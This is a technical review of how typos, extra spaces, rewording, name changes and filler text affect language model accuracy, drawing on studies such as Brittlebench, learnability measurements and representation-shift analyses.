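| Rewording (3) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Added persona, emotion or explanation (3) | 1.6 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Characters around the prompt (3) | 1.9 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

On average, GPT-5 lost almost as much to rewording as to word-level noise. Noise looks much more harmful than rewording for both models when only the worst result from each group is compared. But there were six noise changes and three rewording changes, and the worst of six will tend to look worse than the worst of three even if the two groups are equally harmful. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its losses may not be typical of its usual settings.

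The contrast does hold for Claude Opus 4.5, and it goes against the idea that bigger changes do more harm. Rewording the whole question barely lowered the model's score. Runs of extra spaces, which don't change any letters, lowered it most, by 6.5 points, and typos in about half of the words lowered it by 4.3. However, GPT-4o wrote the rewordings and may have made some questions clearer. *Brittlebench* includes neither negation nor changed names, so its results can't show how they compare with typos.

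The best evidence on whether the number of changed names matters comes from work on privacy. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) replaced names and other identifying details with numbered labels, so that every "London" in a text became the same location label. They tested five models on eleven benchmarks. Two of these, RGB and MUSR, contain far more entities than most of the others. RGB requires models to find and combine facts from supplied documents, and MUSR requires reasoning in several steps.

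| | RGB | MUSR |
|---|---|---|
| Entities per question, counting repeats | 79 | 67 |
| Different entities per question | 35 | 9 |
| Mean score of the five models, original | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Mean score, anonymised | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The score on RGB halved, while the score on MUSR barely changed. Deußer and colleagues found no significant correlation between the drop in a benchmark's score and its total number of entities, its number of different entities or the length of its questions. With only eleven benchmarks, they could have missed a moderate correlation. Their published averages give a correlation of about 0.9 between the drop and the number of different entities, but without RGB it is about −0.3.

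What replaced the entities mattered more than how many there were. On MUSR, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with numbered labels but only 0.52 when a single "redacted" marker replaced every entity. Numbered labels keep the people and places in a problem distinct, but they can still remove information that a question depends on. In one science question about solar eclipses, "Earth" and "Sun" became location labels, and the model chose a wrong answer. These results don't show what happens when one name replaces another, such as Oslo for Lisbon, because the replacements were labels rather than names.

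### Edit distance, perplexity and embeddings

A count of edits is a crude measure, and researchers have tried several others. *Edit distance* is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. *Perplexity* measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. *Embedding distance* is the distance between the lists of numbers a model computes for two texts, and it tends to be small when their meanings are similar.

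Perçin and colleagues found that neither perplexity nor embedding distance accounted for the harm. Typos raised perplexity, but GPT-4o's rewordings of the questions had lower perplexity than the originals and still usually made the results worse. Formal rewordings and the lighter level of typos stayed closest to the original questions in embedding distance, yet on Natural Questions the rewordings lowered BGE-base's score by 3 points and the typos lowered it by 15.

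Edit distance is also a poor guide to whether the meaning has changed. Tran had a language model judge whether 313 pairs of original and edited texts meant the same thing. Edit distance had a rank correlation of only −0.37 with that judgement (a perfect relationship would give −1), while embedding similarity had one of 0.57. Tran's swaps of easily confused words could flip an answer even when the number of tokens stayed the same.

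Edits of the same size can affect a model differently depending on the text. *SALMAN* (2025) scored texts by how fragile a model's response to them was expected to be, then applied edits of equal edit distance to the most and least fragile 1%. The model's internal representations moved further for the most fragile texts.

Ismailov and Asanova compared nine measures of how much an edited programming problem differed from the original. When they deleted text, the problems whose programs failed the original tests had lost somewhat more words than those whose programs passed, by about 0.3 standard deviations. When they swapped decisive words, two measures of change in meaning gave opposite results, with embedding distance larger in one group and a composite score larger in the other. A measure that predicts the effect of deletions may therefore be of little use for predicting the effect of a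 swapped word.

*CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for searching computer code, also gives some support to the number of edits as an explanation. The share of altered tokens predicted how far a piece of code's embedding moved, and did so better than the code's length or complexity. But a shift in an embedding is not an error, and *CLARC* uses this measure partly because search results depend on too many other things.

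Predicting individual failures is harder still. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) collected 11,469 questions with nine rewordings each and tried to predict which versions a model would answer correctly. On the questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, a classifier trained to predict this was right about 66% of the time. When Llama 3.1 was asked whether it could answer, its replies were right less than half the time, mainly because they were nearly always yes.

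Counting edits is useful for comparing a few typos with many, but it can't show whether a typo will do more harm than a new name or a "not", since each may change only one word.

### Separating difficulty from wording

*Brittlebench* also tries to measure how much of a model's success depends on the question and how much on its wording. Let *Y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *D* the question and *P* the version of its wording. The variance of *Y*, a measure of how much the results vary, then splits into two parts:

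Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first part is the variance of the questions' average scores, with each question's score averaged over all its versions. It is large when a model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The second part is the variance among the versions of each question, averaged over the questions. It is large when a model gets the same question right in one version and wrong in another. The model's *brittleness score* is the second part divided by the total.

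Here is an invented example with four questions in four versions.

| | Original | Typos | Extra spaces | Reworded | Average | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four averages have a variance of 0.125, and the variance within questions also averages 0.125. Half of the total variance of 0.25 is within questions, so the brittleness score is 50%. But accuracy is 50% in every column, because typos and extra spaces made the answer to Question 2 wrong and the answer to Question 3 right. A high brittleness score therefore doesn't mean that the changes lowered accuracy.

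The score was about half for most of the open-weight models, which anyone can download, and a little over a quarter for the two commercial models. The Meta team treat these figures as upper limits because they ran each version only once, so some answers may have changed by chance. The figures also combine every kind of change in the benchmark, so they don't show how much of the variance typos alone caused.

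Difficulty can also affect how much of the variance the formula assigns to wording. If a model finds every question so hard that it guesses among four options each time, it will get about a quarter of the versions of each question right. All the questions will then look equally hard, and nearly all the variance will count as brittleness. Two benchmarks had brittleness scores above half: MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The Meta team suggest that many models have reached similar levels of competence on these benchmarks and so differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. For GPQA, guessing is at least as plausible an explanation. *LANTERN* found no clear effect of typos on GPQA either, which it attributes to the questions' difficulty overshadowing small changes to the text.

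### Do hard questions break more easily?

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for a link with difficulty. Xie and colleagues took 12,000 instructions, had a model write ten variants of each, and had another model grade the responses from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average grades also had more consistent grades, and a straight line relating the two accounted for 70% of the variation in the averages. They call this relationship a scaling law.

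Much of that relationship may come from how the two figures are calculated. If ten versions of an instruction score 90 and one scores 10, the average falls to 83 and the standard deviation rises to about 23. Another instruction that scores 90 every time has a higher average and a standard deviation of zero, but it isn't necessarily easier, since the first also scored 90 on ten of its eleven versions. A fairer test would measure difficulty on the original wording alone and instability on the variants.

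Comparisons between easy and hard questions give mixed results. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), rewording lowered scores by up to 10 points on the easier half of the ARC science test and by 6 to 7 points on the harder half. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Mistral-7B lost 16 points on a vaccine task where it had scored 69% on clean text, and 10 and 11 points on two tasks where it had scored 54% and 50%. But Ismailov and Asanova found that some edits to programming problems, deleting text and inserting obscure jargon, lowered pass rates most on the hard problems.

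Losses of accuracy are a poor test of this idea because a model can lose only the answers it had right. It has more of those on easy questions, which could hide a real tendency for answers to hard questions to be fragile. The share of answers that change avoids this problem, and it can vary even when the questions stay the same. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) tested Llama 3 70B on a single medical task with many differently worded instructions. Among instructions that produced similar accuracy, the share of answers that changed after a slight rewording varied widely.

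### Stable averages, unstable answers

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) measured instability without editing the questions. They placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before each question and compared the results with those for the question alone. They collected 20 answers under each condition and subtracted the change that random variation would produce. The table gives their results for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in percentage points.

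| Model | Net change in accuracy | Average size of change per question | Average loss on the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Grok's accuracy hardly changed, yet on the worst-affected tenth of the questions its chance of a right answer fell by 21 points on average. Across all four benchmarks in the study, the average size of change reached 13.6 points and the loss on the worst tenth reached 53.2. These figures may be too low, because the study averaged results over ten different blocks of made-up words before measuring the size of the change, so if one block helped with a question and another hurt, their effects cancelled out.

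Adding as few as ten tokens of made-up words had a measurable effect, and longer blocks generally had a larger one. Short and long blocks also affected different questions. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between the changes caused by 10 tokens and those caused by 10,000 was only 0.08.

On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, which suggests that the changes did not come from some questions simply being fragile. Results on questions that judges flagged as ambiguous were no more likely to change than results on others. A model's own uncertainty was a slightly better predictor. If a model sometimes got a question right and sometimes wrong without the extra text, its results on that question tended to change more with the text (rank correlation 0.21), but this barely predicted whether they would improve or worsen.

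Step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-4.1's average change on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points. It helped less with typos and similar noise in *Brittlebench*, where it reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. The noise also made the written reasoning worse, which may be why the benefit was small.

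## Are models more easily upset by changes that are easier to detect?

Zhang and colleagues based their explanation on how a particular model responds to a particular kind of change, which counting edits and ranking questions by difficulty both leave out. They measured how readily a model learns to tell perturbed texts from clean ones from only a few perturbed examples, and called this *learnability*. They then tested whether a model loses more accuracy under the perturbations it learns to detect more easily.

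Zhang and colleagues reasoned that an easily detected change gives the model a strong signal, which it is then likely to use in its predictions even though the signal carries no information about the right answer. It would also have been reasonable to guess that models cope better with changes they can easily detect. A model that can recognise leet spelling, which turns "great" into "gr34t", might be better able to ignore it.

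### How to measure learnability

The procedure turns detection into a classification task:

1. Discard the dataset's real labels and give every text a new label, 0 or 1, at random.
2. Perturb each training text labelled 1 with probability *p*, and leave the texts labelled 0 alone.
3. Train the model to predict the random labels.
4. Give the test texts random labels too. Measure the model's accuracy on them twice, first with no perturbations and then with the perturbation applied to the texts labelled 1.

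Learnability at *p* is the difference between the two accuracies:

learnability(*p*) = accuracy on the perturbed test set − accuracy on the unperturbed test set

An unperturbed text contains no clue to its random label, so the second accuracy stays close to 50% however good the model is. The difference therefore can't go much above 0.5.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The training set has 1,000 film reviews, 500 of them labelled 1, and *p* is 0.1, so about 50 of those 500 contain leet spelling. The test set has 100 reviews with each label. Without perturbations, the trained model answers "0" almost every time. It gets 96 of the reviews labelled 0 right and 4 of those labelled 1, so its accuracy is 50%. When the test reviews labelled 1 are in leet spelling, it gets 90 of them right, and its accuracy rises to 186 out of 200, or 93%. Learnability is 0.93 − 0.50 = 0.43. In a second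 run with misplaced spaces instead of leet spelling, the model gets only 30 of the perturbed reviews right, so its accuracy is 63% and learnability is 0.13.

The result depends on *p*, because more perturbed examples make the task easier. To get one figure for each model and perturbation, Zhang and colleagues plotted learnability against *p* and took the area under the curve, with *p* on a logarithmic scale. They call this area the average learnability. For neighbouring values of *p*, it is roughly

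average learnability ≈ Σ (log *p*ᵢ₊₁ − log *p*ᵢ) × (*L*ᵢ + *L*ᵢ₊₁) / 2

where *L*ᵢ is the learnability at *p*ᵢ. The next table continues the invented example, using natural logarithms.

| | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 1 | Average learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leet spelling | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 1.66 |
| Misplaced spaces | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.82 |

When every text in one group is perturbed, the model detects both changes almost equally well. But it needs far fewer examples to detect leet spelling than the other change, and the logarithmic scale gives that difference more weight. The "average" is an area, so it can exceed 1 even though no single difference can exceed about 0.5.

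### Why the labels are random

Real labels are correlated with many other features of the text. If the experimenters had kept them and perturbed only the favourable reviews, a model could have scored well by recognising words such as "wonderful", and its accuracy would not have shown whether it had detected the changed spelling. Favourable wording would have been a *confounder*, a factor correlated with both the perturbation and the label. Random labels spread favourable reviews, long reviews and reviews of horror films about equally over the two groups. The perturbation is then the only systematic difference between the groups, so a model can beat chance only by detecting it.

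Doctors assign patients to a drug or a placebo at random for the same reason, and Zhang and colleagues use the language of such trials. The perturbation is the treatment. The outcome for a text is 1 if the model predicts its random label and 0 if it doesn't. For text *i*, with label *l*ᵢ, the effect of the treatment is

effectᵢ = [*f*(*x*ᵢ\*) = *l*ᵢ] − [*f*(*x*ᵢ) = *l*ᵢ]

Here *x*ᵢ is the unperturbed text, *x*ᵢ\* is the version in the perturbed test set and *f* is the trained model. Each bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The mean over all test texts, called the *average treatment effect*, equals the difference in accuracy. In the leet example, the model classified 86 more of the 100 reviews labelled 1 correctly when they were perturbed. The perturbation didn't change the other 100 reviews, so the average effect is 86/200, or 0.43. An experimenter can run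 a trained model on both versions of a text, whereas a doctor sees only one of the two outcomes for each patient.

This supports only the claim that the perturbation causes changes in the predictions of a model trained to detect it. It can't show that high learnability makes an ordinary sentiment classifier fragile.

### The link with lost accuracy

Zhang and colleagues tested three pre-trained models (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) and TextRNN, a simpler network that reads a text one word at a time. Their texts were film reviews from IMDB, business reviews from Yelp and question pairs from Quora. They applied eight perturbations: keyboard typos, shuffled words, random capitals, inserted abbreviations, misplaced spaces, duplicated punctuation (except on Yelp), leet spelling and letters replaced by similar-looking characters. They used eight values of *p* and repeated the training with three random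 seeds.

On IMDB, average learnability ranged from 1.36 for misplaced spaces to 2.07 for leet spelling. Look-alike characters were also near the top, and duplicated punctuation was near the bottom. Zhang and colleagues suggest that leet spelling and look-alike characters are easy to detect because they disrupt how the tokenizer splits words. Misplaced spaces and duplicated punctuation disrupt it less, and the models' training text may also have contained many examples of both.

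They measured robustness in a separate experiment, with classifiers trained on clean texts and their real labels. The table shows how the results of the two experiments relate. A rank correlation compares the order of two sets of figures, and −1 would mean that one order is the exact reverse of the other. *Data augmentation* means adding perturbed examples to the training data.

| Texts | Learnability and robustness | Learnability and gain from data augmentation |
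|---|---|---|
| IMDB | −0.64 | 0.76 |
| Yelp | −0.82 | 0.85 |
| Quora | −0.70 | 0.75 |

Robustness is the change in accuracy, so the negative correlations in the first column mean that models lost more accuracy under the perturbations they detected more easily. The pattern appears in all three datasets, one of which involves comparing questions instead of judging reviews. This pattern was the first quantitative account of why models cope better with some perturbations than with others, and it summarizes these eight fairly well.

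However, this evidence is weaker than it seems. The 32 pairs (four models times eight perturbations) aren't independent, because each perturbation appears four times. If leet spelling is both easy to detect and harmful for one model, it probably is for the others too. The 95% interval around −0.64 is therefore probably wider than the range of about −0.4 to −0.8 that 32 independent pairs would give. Pooling the pairs also mixes the question of which perturbation harms a given model most with the question of which model a given perturbation harms most. Only the first question is about differences between kinds of change.

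Learnability correlated most strongly with robustness at *p* = 0.02, when only one in fifty of the training texts in the perturbed group contained the perturbation. The correlation weakened at higher values of *p*. This fits the hypothesis, which is about how little evidence a model needs to detect a perturbation. With enough examples, a model can learn to detect almost any of these perturbations, so they differ little in learnability and the correlation weakens.

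The amount of damage to the text could also explain the whole pattern. A perturbation that damages more of the text should be both easier to detect and more harmful, even if detection had no influence on accuracy. Leet spelling, for example, can alter letters in many words of a review, while duplicated punctuation alters no letters. Testing perturbations that do equal damage would help separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that learnability causes low robustness.

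### The gain from training on perturbed texts

Their second hypothesis was that augmentation helps most with the perturbations a model detects most readily. Three accuracies are involved:

- *A*₁: trained on clean texts, tested on clean texts
- *A*₂: trained on clean texts, tested on perturbed texts
- *A*₃: trained with perturbed texts added, tested on perturbed texts

From these they calculated

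- robustness = *A*₂ − *A*₁
- gain from augmentation = *A*₃ − *A*₂

Zhang and colleagues also report that augmentation gave larger gains where robustness was lower. Part of that relationship is arithmetic, because *A*₂ appears in both formulas with opposite signs. Suppose the three accuracies are 90%, 80% and 88%, so robustness is −10 points and the gain is 8. If an unlucky set of typos had lowered *A*₂ to 77%, robustness would have been −13 and the gain 11, with no change in how well augmentation worked. Even if the three accuracies varied independently and equally widely, robustness and the gain would correlate at −0.5.

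A simple objection is that a model with more errors has more room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues respond by pointing to learnability. They think augmentation works better only against perturbations that a model is sensitive to, and they measured that sensitivity in a separate experiment that shares no term with the gain from augmentation.

The separate experiment removes the arithmetical problem but doesn't fully answer the objection. If augmentation restores most of the lost accuracy, the gain will be nearly as large as the loss. Anything that predicts the loss will then also predict the gain, so the two columns of the table will show the same finding.

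The figures are weak evidence that learnability predicts the gain partly for reasons other than its link with robustness. If that link were the only reason, learnability should correlate no more strongly with the gain than with robustness. Its correlation with the gain was slightly stronger on all three datasets, by 0.12, 0.03 and 0.05, but with so few perturbations, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

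### Easy features and hard ones

Earlier research had shown that whether a model learns to rely on a feature depends partly on how easy the feature is to detect. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) gave models training sentences in which two features predicted the label. The *target feature* always gave the right label, while the *spurious feature* usually occurred alongside it but didn't determine the label.

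One task was to decide whether a sentence is grammatical. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" isn't, because "ever" needs a negation in the right position. The position of the negation is the target feature, and the presence of a negation word is the spurious feature. A model that only checks for "no" or "not" will accept both sentences.

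Lovering and colleagues measured the *extractability* of each feature, meaning how easily a model can learn to recover it. They used description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's value for every sentence to someone who already has the model's representations of the sentences. If a model quickly learns to predict the feature, there is less left to transmit and the description is short. They then compared the two features:

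relative extractability of the target = description length of the spurious feature / description length of the target feature

A high value means the target is comparatively easy to learn. Across 20 grammatical tasks, Lovering and colleagues increased the share of training sentences that had the spurious feature without the target from none to half, and recorded the smallest share at which a model scored almost perfectly. The easier the target was relative to the spurious feature, the fewer such sentences the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2.

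The effect can be large, as an experiment with sequences of ten numbers shows. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target feature was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, a small network learned the right rule even though only one in a thousand sequences contradicted the wrong one. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, which is harder to detect, the network still made errors after seeing far more contradictory examples. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to models trained by rewarding their outputs.

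Learnability applies much the same idea to perturbations, since it is also higher when a model learns quickly from little evidence. But Lovering and colleagues' models saw the spurious feature together with a label in training, and could learn to rely on it. The classifiers in Zhang and colleagues' robustness test had trained only on clean texts, so they can't have learned leet spelling as a cue for favourable or unfavourable reviews. Extractability explains how an easy cue in the training data becomes a shortcut, but not why an easily detected change that the model never saw in training should push an answer in the wrong direction.

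Lovering and colleagues also say that they haven't shown causation. They propose testing for it by training a model on an intermediate task that makes a feature easier to extract, then checking whether the model relies on that feature more after fine-tuning. The same design could test the effect of learnability by making a model better at detecting one perturbation, holding everything else as constant as possible, and measuring whether the model becomes less robust.

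Studies of *debiasing*, or training a model not to rely on spurious cues, show that a cue can be easy to detect in a model's representations even when the model doesn't rely on it heavily. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that the harder they pushed a model to ignore a bias, the more clearly its internal representations encoded that bias. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports a similar result for negation words in a fact-checking dataset. Every debiasing method in the comparison except the paper's own made these words easier to detect from the model's representations than from those of ordinary BERT. These results concern cues that the models met in training, so they don't refute Zhang and colleagues, but they do show that a clearly encoded feature is not always a sign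 of weakness.

### What the theory predicts for names and negation

All eight perturbations in the learnability study are surface noise because of the selection rules described earlier. The theory is therefore untested on changed names and negation, and it isn't clear that it could apply to either as it stands.

The difficulty with negation goes deeper than a missing experiment. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate features that a model should ignore from features that it needs but can't rely on alone. They use two probabilities:

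- *Probability of necessity*: given a text that has the feature and a certain label, the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature.
- *Probability of sufficiency*: given a text with neither the feature nor the label, the chance that adding the feature would produce the label.

A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so a model should give the same answer whoever directed the film. The word "not" is often necessary, because removing it can reverse the meaning, but it is rarely sufficient, because its effect depends on the words around it. An invariance test is therefore suitable for changes to the director's name but not for changes to negation.

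Joshi and colleagues also explain why a feature can remain easy to extract after debiasing. They trained RoBERTa to classify whether one sentence follows from another, using data balanced so that a chosen feature no longer predicted the label. When the feature was two exclamation marks, which are irrelevant to the answer, balancing lowered its extractability score from 47.6 to 10.2. When the feature was word overlap between the two sentences, which is relevant, the score hardly changed, from 3.5 to 3.6. The model still needed the overlap information for the task, so training on balanced data did not remove it. Removing this information from the model's representations lowered its accuracy, whereas removing information about the exclamation marks did not.

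A model must detect a necessary feature to answer correctly. An experimenter could measure the learnability of an inserted "not", because random labels require no judgement about meaning, but the prediction might well be the reverse of the one for typos. A model that misses the "not" will repeat its old answer and be wrong, so models that detect negation more readily should, if anything, be more robust to it.

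Even that prediction would be unreliable, because a model can detect a "not" without working out how it changes the meaning. RoBERTa seems to have done this on the Quora questions in CheckList, where it passed the simpler negation test but failed the harder one almost every time.

Testing for this kind of partial understanding is awkward, since an experimenter has to keep the feature and change the words around it, which introduces new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two test sets for word overlap, neither of which measures reliance on overlap alone. Both contain pairs of sentences that share most of their words although the second doesn't follow from the first. RoBERTa got 94% of the pairs right in one set but 56% in the other, where the pairs required grammar that the model's training data seldom contained.

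The problem with names is that learnability depends on which replacements the experimenter chooses. If every city in the perturbed group were changed to Oslo, a model would soon learn that "Oslo" marks the group. If each city were instead replaced with another drawn at random from the same dataset, the new texts would look like the old ones, learnability would be close to zero, and the theory would predict almost no loss of accuracy.

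The CheckList results give some reason to doubt that prediction. New names changed BERT's sentiment predictions slightly more often than swapped letters did. On the Quora questions, new names changed fewer predictions than swapped letters did, but still a good many. This suggests that hard-to-detect changes can still upset a model, but the evidence is indirect, because no one measured how learnable those replacements were and a changed prediction isn't always a worse one.

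A single learnability score can't account for which question is asked, either. In the hotel example, the "not" is equally easy to detect whether someone asks about the city or about cleanliness, but only the answer about cleanliness should change.

### Evidence from larger models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have replicated the learnability experiment on a large language model. This may be partly because measuring learnability requires training a model on randomly labelled texts, while people normally just prompt large language models. Researchers could fine-tune an open-weight model on random labels, but the result might not hold for the same model when it is only prompted.

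The nearest evidence comes from measurements of how far a perturbation moves a model's internal representations. This distance is not the same as learnability, because a small shift that always goes the same way may be easier to learn than a large one whose direction varies from text to text. Still, Zhang and colleagues' explanation would be more convincing if larger shifts went with more failures, across both perturbations and models.

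The opposite happened in one comparison between models. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on the same school mathematics problems with three kinds of spelling error. The shift in the table is one minus the cosine similarity between the last-layer representations of the clean and misspelled problems, so 0 means they point in the same direction.

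| | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Shift with inserted characters | 0.016 | 0.066 |
| Shift with swapped characters | 0.023 | 0.105 |
| Shift with wrong keys | 0.020 | 0.082 |
| Right answers that stayed right | 60–72% | 87–90% |

Llama's representations shifted about four times as far, yet many more of its correct answers stayed correct. Different models may spread their representations out differently, so the shifts aren't strictly comparable, but a large shift doesn't have to mean many failures.

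Within a single model, the evidence supports the hypothesis better. Labiosa and colleagues compared problems that Phi-3.5 got wrong after the perturbation with those it still got right. In the deep layers, the representations of the failed problems had moved further, by 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations for most perturbations and by about 0.9 when words were replaced with others that sound alike. The shift in the last layer alone predicted failure only weakly.

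Labiosa and colleagues also tested which layers mattered most by replacing the perturbed representations with clean ones, one layer at a time, and counting how many failed answers became right. In the two models where this method worked reliably, replacement tended to help least in the layers whose representations had shifted most, with rank correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. Neighbouring layers behave alike, so each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations.

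Any test of the theory also depends on the measure of harm. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 encyclopedia text altered in several ways. Typos in 30% of the characters moved the model's continuation further from its usual output than random replacements for 30% of the tokens did (0.80 against 0.58, on a scale from 0 to 1). But the text with random tokens was less probable under the model, with an improbability score of 8.6 against 7.2 for the text with typos and 3.9 for the clean text. Typos were more harmful on the first measure and random tokens on the second, so learnability couldn't predict both rankings.

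Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine individual failures in more detail in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*. They tested Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B on 500 multiple-choice questions and six already published rewrites of each, which for instance add irrelevant information or rearrange the grammar. After a rewrite, 8% of Qwen's correct answers and 7% of Gemma's became wrong.

To predict which ones, Hu and colleagues used three quantities:

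- how far the right option's score was ahead of its nearest rival on the original question
- how far the rewrite had moved the internal representation at a chosen layer
- how much that shift grew or shrank over the next few layers

They tested the resulting predictor on questions and kinds of rewrite it had not been trained on. Given a randomly chosen failure and a randomly chosen success, it would rate the failure as riskier 95% of the time for Qwen and 91% for Gemma, where guessing would give 50%. Much of this accuracy came from the lead on the original question. In an early version of the Qwen analysis, the lead alone gave 87%, and adding two measures of the shift raised that to 91%.

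The direction of the shift mattered as well as its size. On new questions from a logical reading test, Hu and colleagues adjusted one component of Qwen towards its state on the original wording, which corrected 13 of 27 wrong answers. Adjustments of the same size in random directions corrected none in 108 attempts. The researchers had refined their method after a first version showed no clear benefit, but they fixed the rules before testing these questions. This fills part of the gap in Zhang and colleagues' reasoning, since an easily detected shift may do little harm if it is in a direction that doesn't affect the answer.

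Whether a rewrite caused a wrong answer also depended on the order of the answer options, which has nothing to do with the perturbation. When Hu and colleagues tested four different orders, 32 rewrites caused a wrong answer in at least one. Of those, 28 did so in only one order, and none did so in all four. Learnability is a single score per model for each kind of perturbation, so it could not have been used to predict that reordering the options would correct most of those answers.

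## Why do typos lower accuracy when people read past them?

Learnability measures how readily a model learns to notice a typo. It doesn't show what a misspelled word does inside a model that hasn't been trained to spot typos. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2018) reported that typos lowered the accuracy of the translation systems of the time. In today's language models, the problem starts with the tokenizer.

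### From letters to an answer

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues gave models dictionary definitions and asked for the word being defined, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". They then inserted a random character into an important word, turning "young" into "youneg".

A person reading "youneg" sees "young" with an extra letter. The tokenizer has a single token for "young" but none for "youneg", so the model receives two tokens, "you" and "neg". To recover the meaning of the phrase, it has to combine them into something close to its usual representation of "young", and then combine that with "swan". It may also manage without the adjective, since "swan" already rules out most answers. The versions of Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters still answered correctly on 86%, 93% and 95% of the definitions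 they had got right before the edit.

Some of the fragments that typos create are harder for a model to use than others. In *LiteToken* (2026), "assembly" is one token, but "asssembly" becomes "ass" and "sembly", and "sembly" is so rare that a model has had little chance to learn what it means. The LiteToken method removes rare tokens like this from the tokenizer's vocabulary, which reduced the loss due to misspellings from 1.8% to 0.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 1.0% to 0.3% for Qwen3-32B.

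### How much accuracy typos cost

Zhu and colleagues measured much larger losses. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks:

- BoolQ, yes/no questions about a passage
- PIQA, choosing the better of two ways to do an everyday physical task
- HellaSwag, choosing the most likely continuation of a text
- GSM8K, school mathematics problems

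They either misspelled 10% of the words, with wrong keys or swapped letters, or added filler words such as "um" at the same rate. The table gives the average drop in accuracy across the four models, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Wrong key | Swapped letters | Filler words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| PIQA | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| HellaSwag | 14 | 15 | 0 |
| GSM8K | 13 | 24 | 0 |

Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with wrong-key typos and to 56.9% with swapped letters, but was still 84.0% with filler words. With wrong-key typos in 30% of the words, it solved 19.1% of the problems. Its accuracy on the yes/no questions fell to 54.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

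Zhu and colleagues conclude that typos harm multi-step reasoning the most, but at the 10% rate this is true only for swapped letters. Wrong-key typos lower accuracy more on PIQA, which requires no arithmetic and little step-by-step reasoning.

The team also tested commercial models on 100 questions per benchmark. GPT-5.4 answered about 91% of the clean questions correctly, with or without reasoning. Wrong keys lowered its average by 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 points with it, and swapped letters lowered it by 5.0 and 8.7 points respectively. GPT-4o lost 8.0 points to wrong keys and 6.0 to swapped letters.

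Zhu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. That is possible, but with so few questions, a gap of about five points between the two settings could be chance. In *Brittlebench*, reasoning slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's losses from noise. Reasoning can also improve accuracy overall even when typos lower it more than they lower the accuracy of direct answers. On GSM8K, GPT-4o solved 42% of the clean problems when it answered directly and 90% when it worked in steps. With swapped letters, it solved 40% and 70%.

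GPT-5.4 is no longer among the newest models. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published comparable typo results for its successors.

### Broken words and diverted attention

Zhu and colleagues propose that a typo lowers accuracy in two ways. It replaces a familiar token with fragments, which give the model the wrong content. The fragments also draw more attention than the original word did, leaving less for the rest of the prompt. The researchers call this effect *attention diversion* and measure it as the share of attention that goes to the misspelled tokens. In one of their checks, the same words received 7.9% of the attention when spelled correctly and 12.1% when misspelled.

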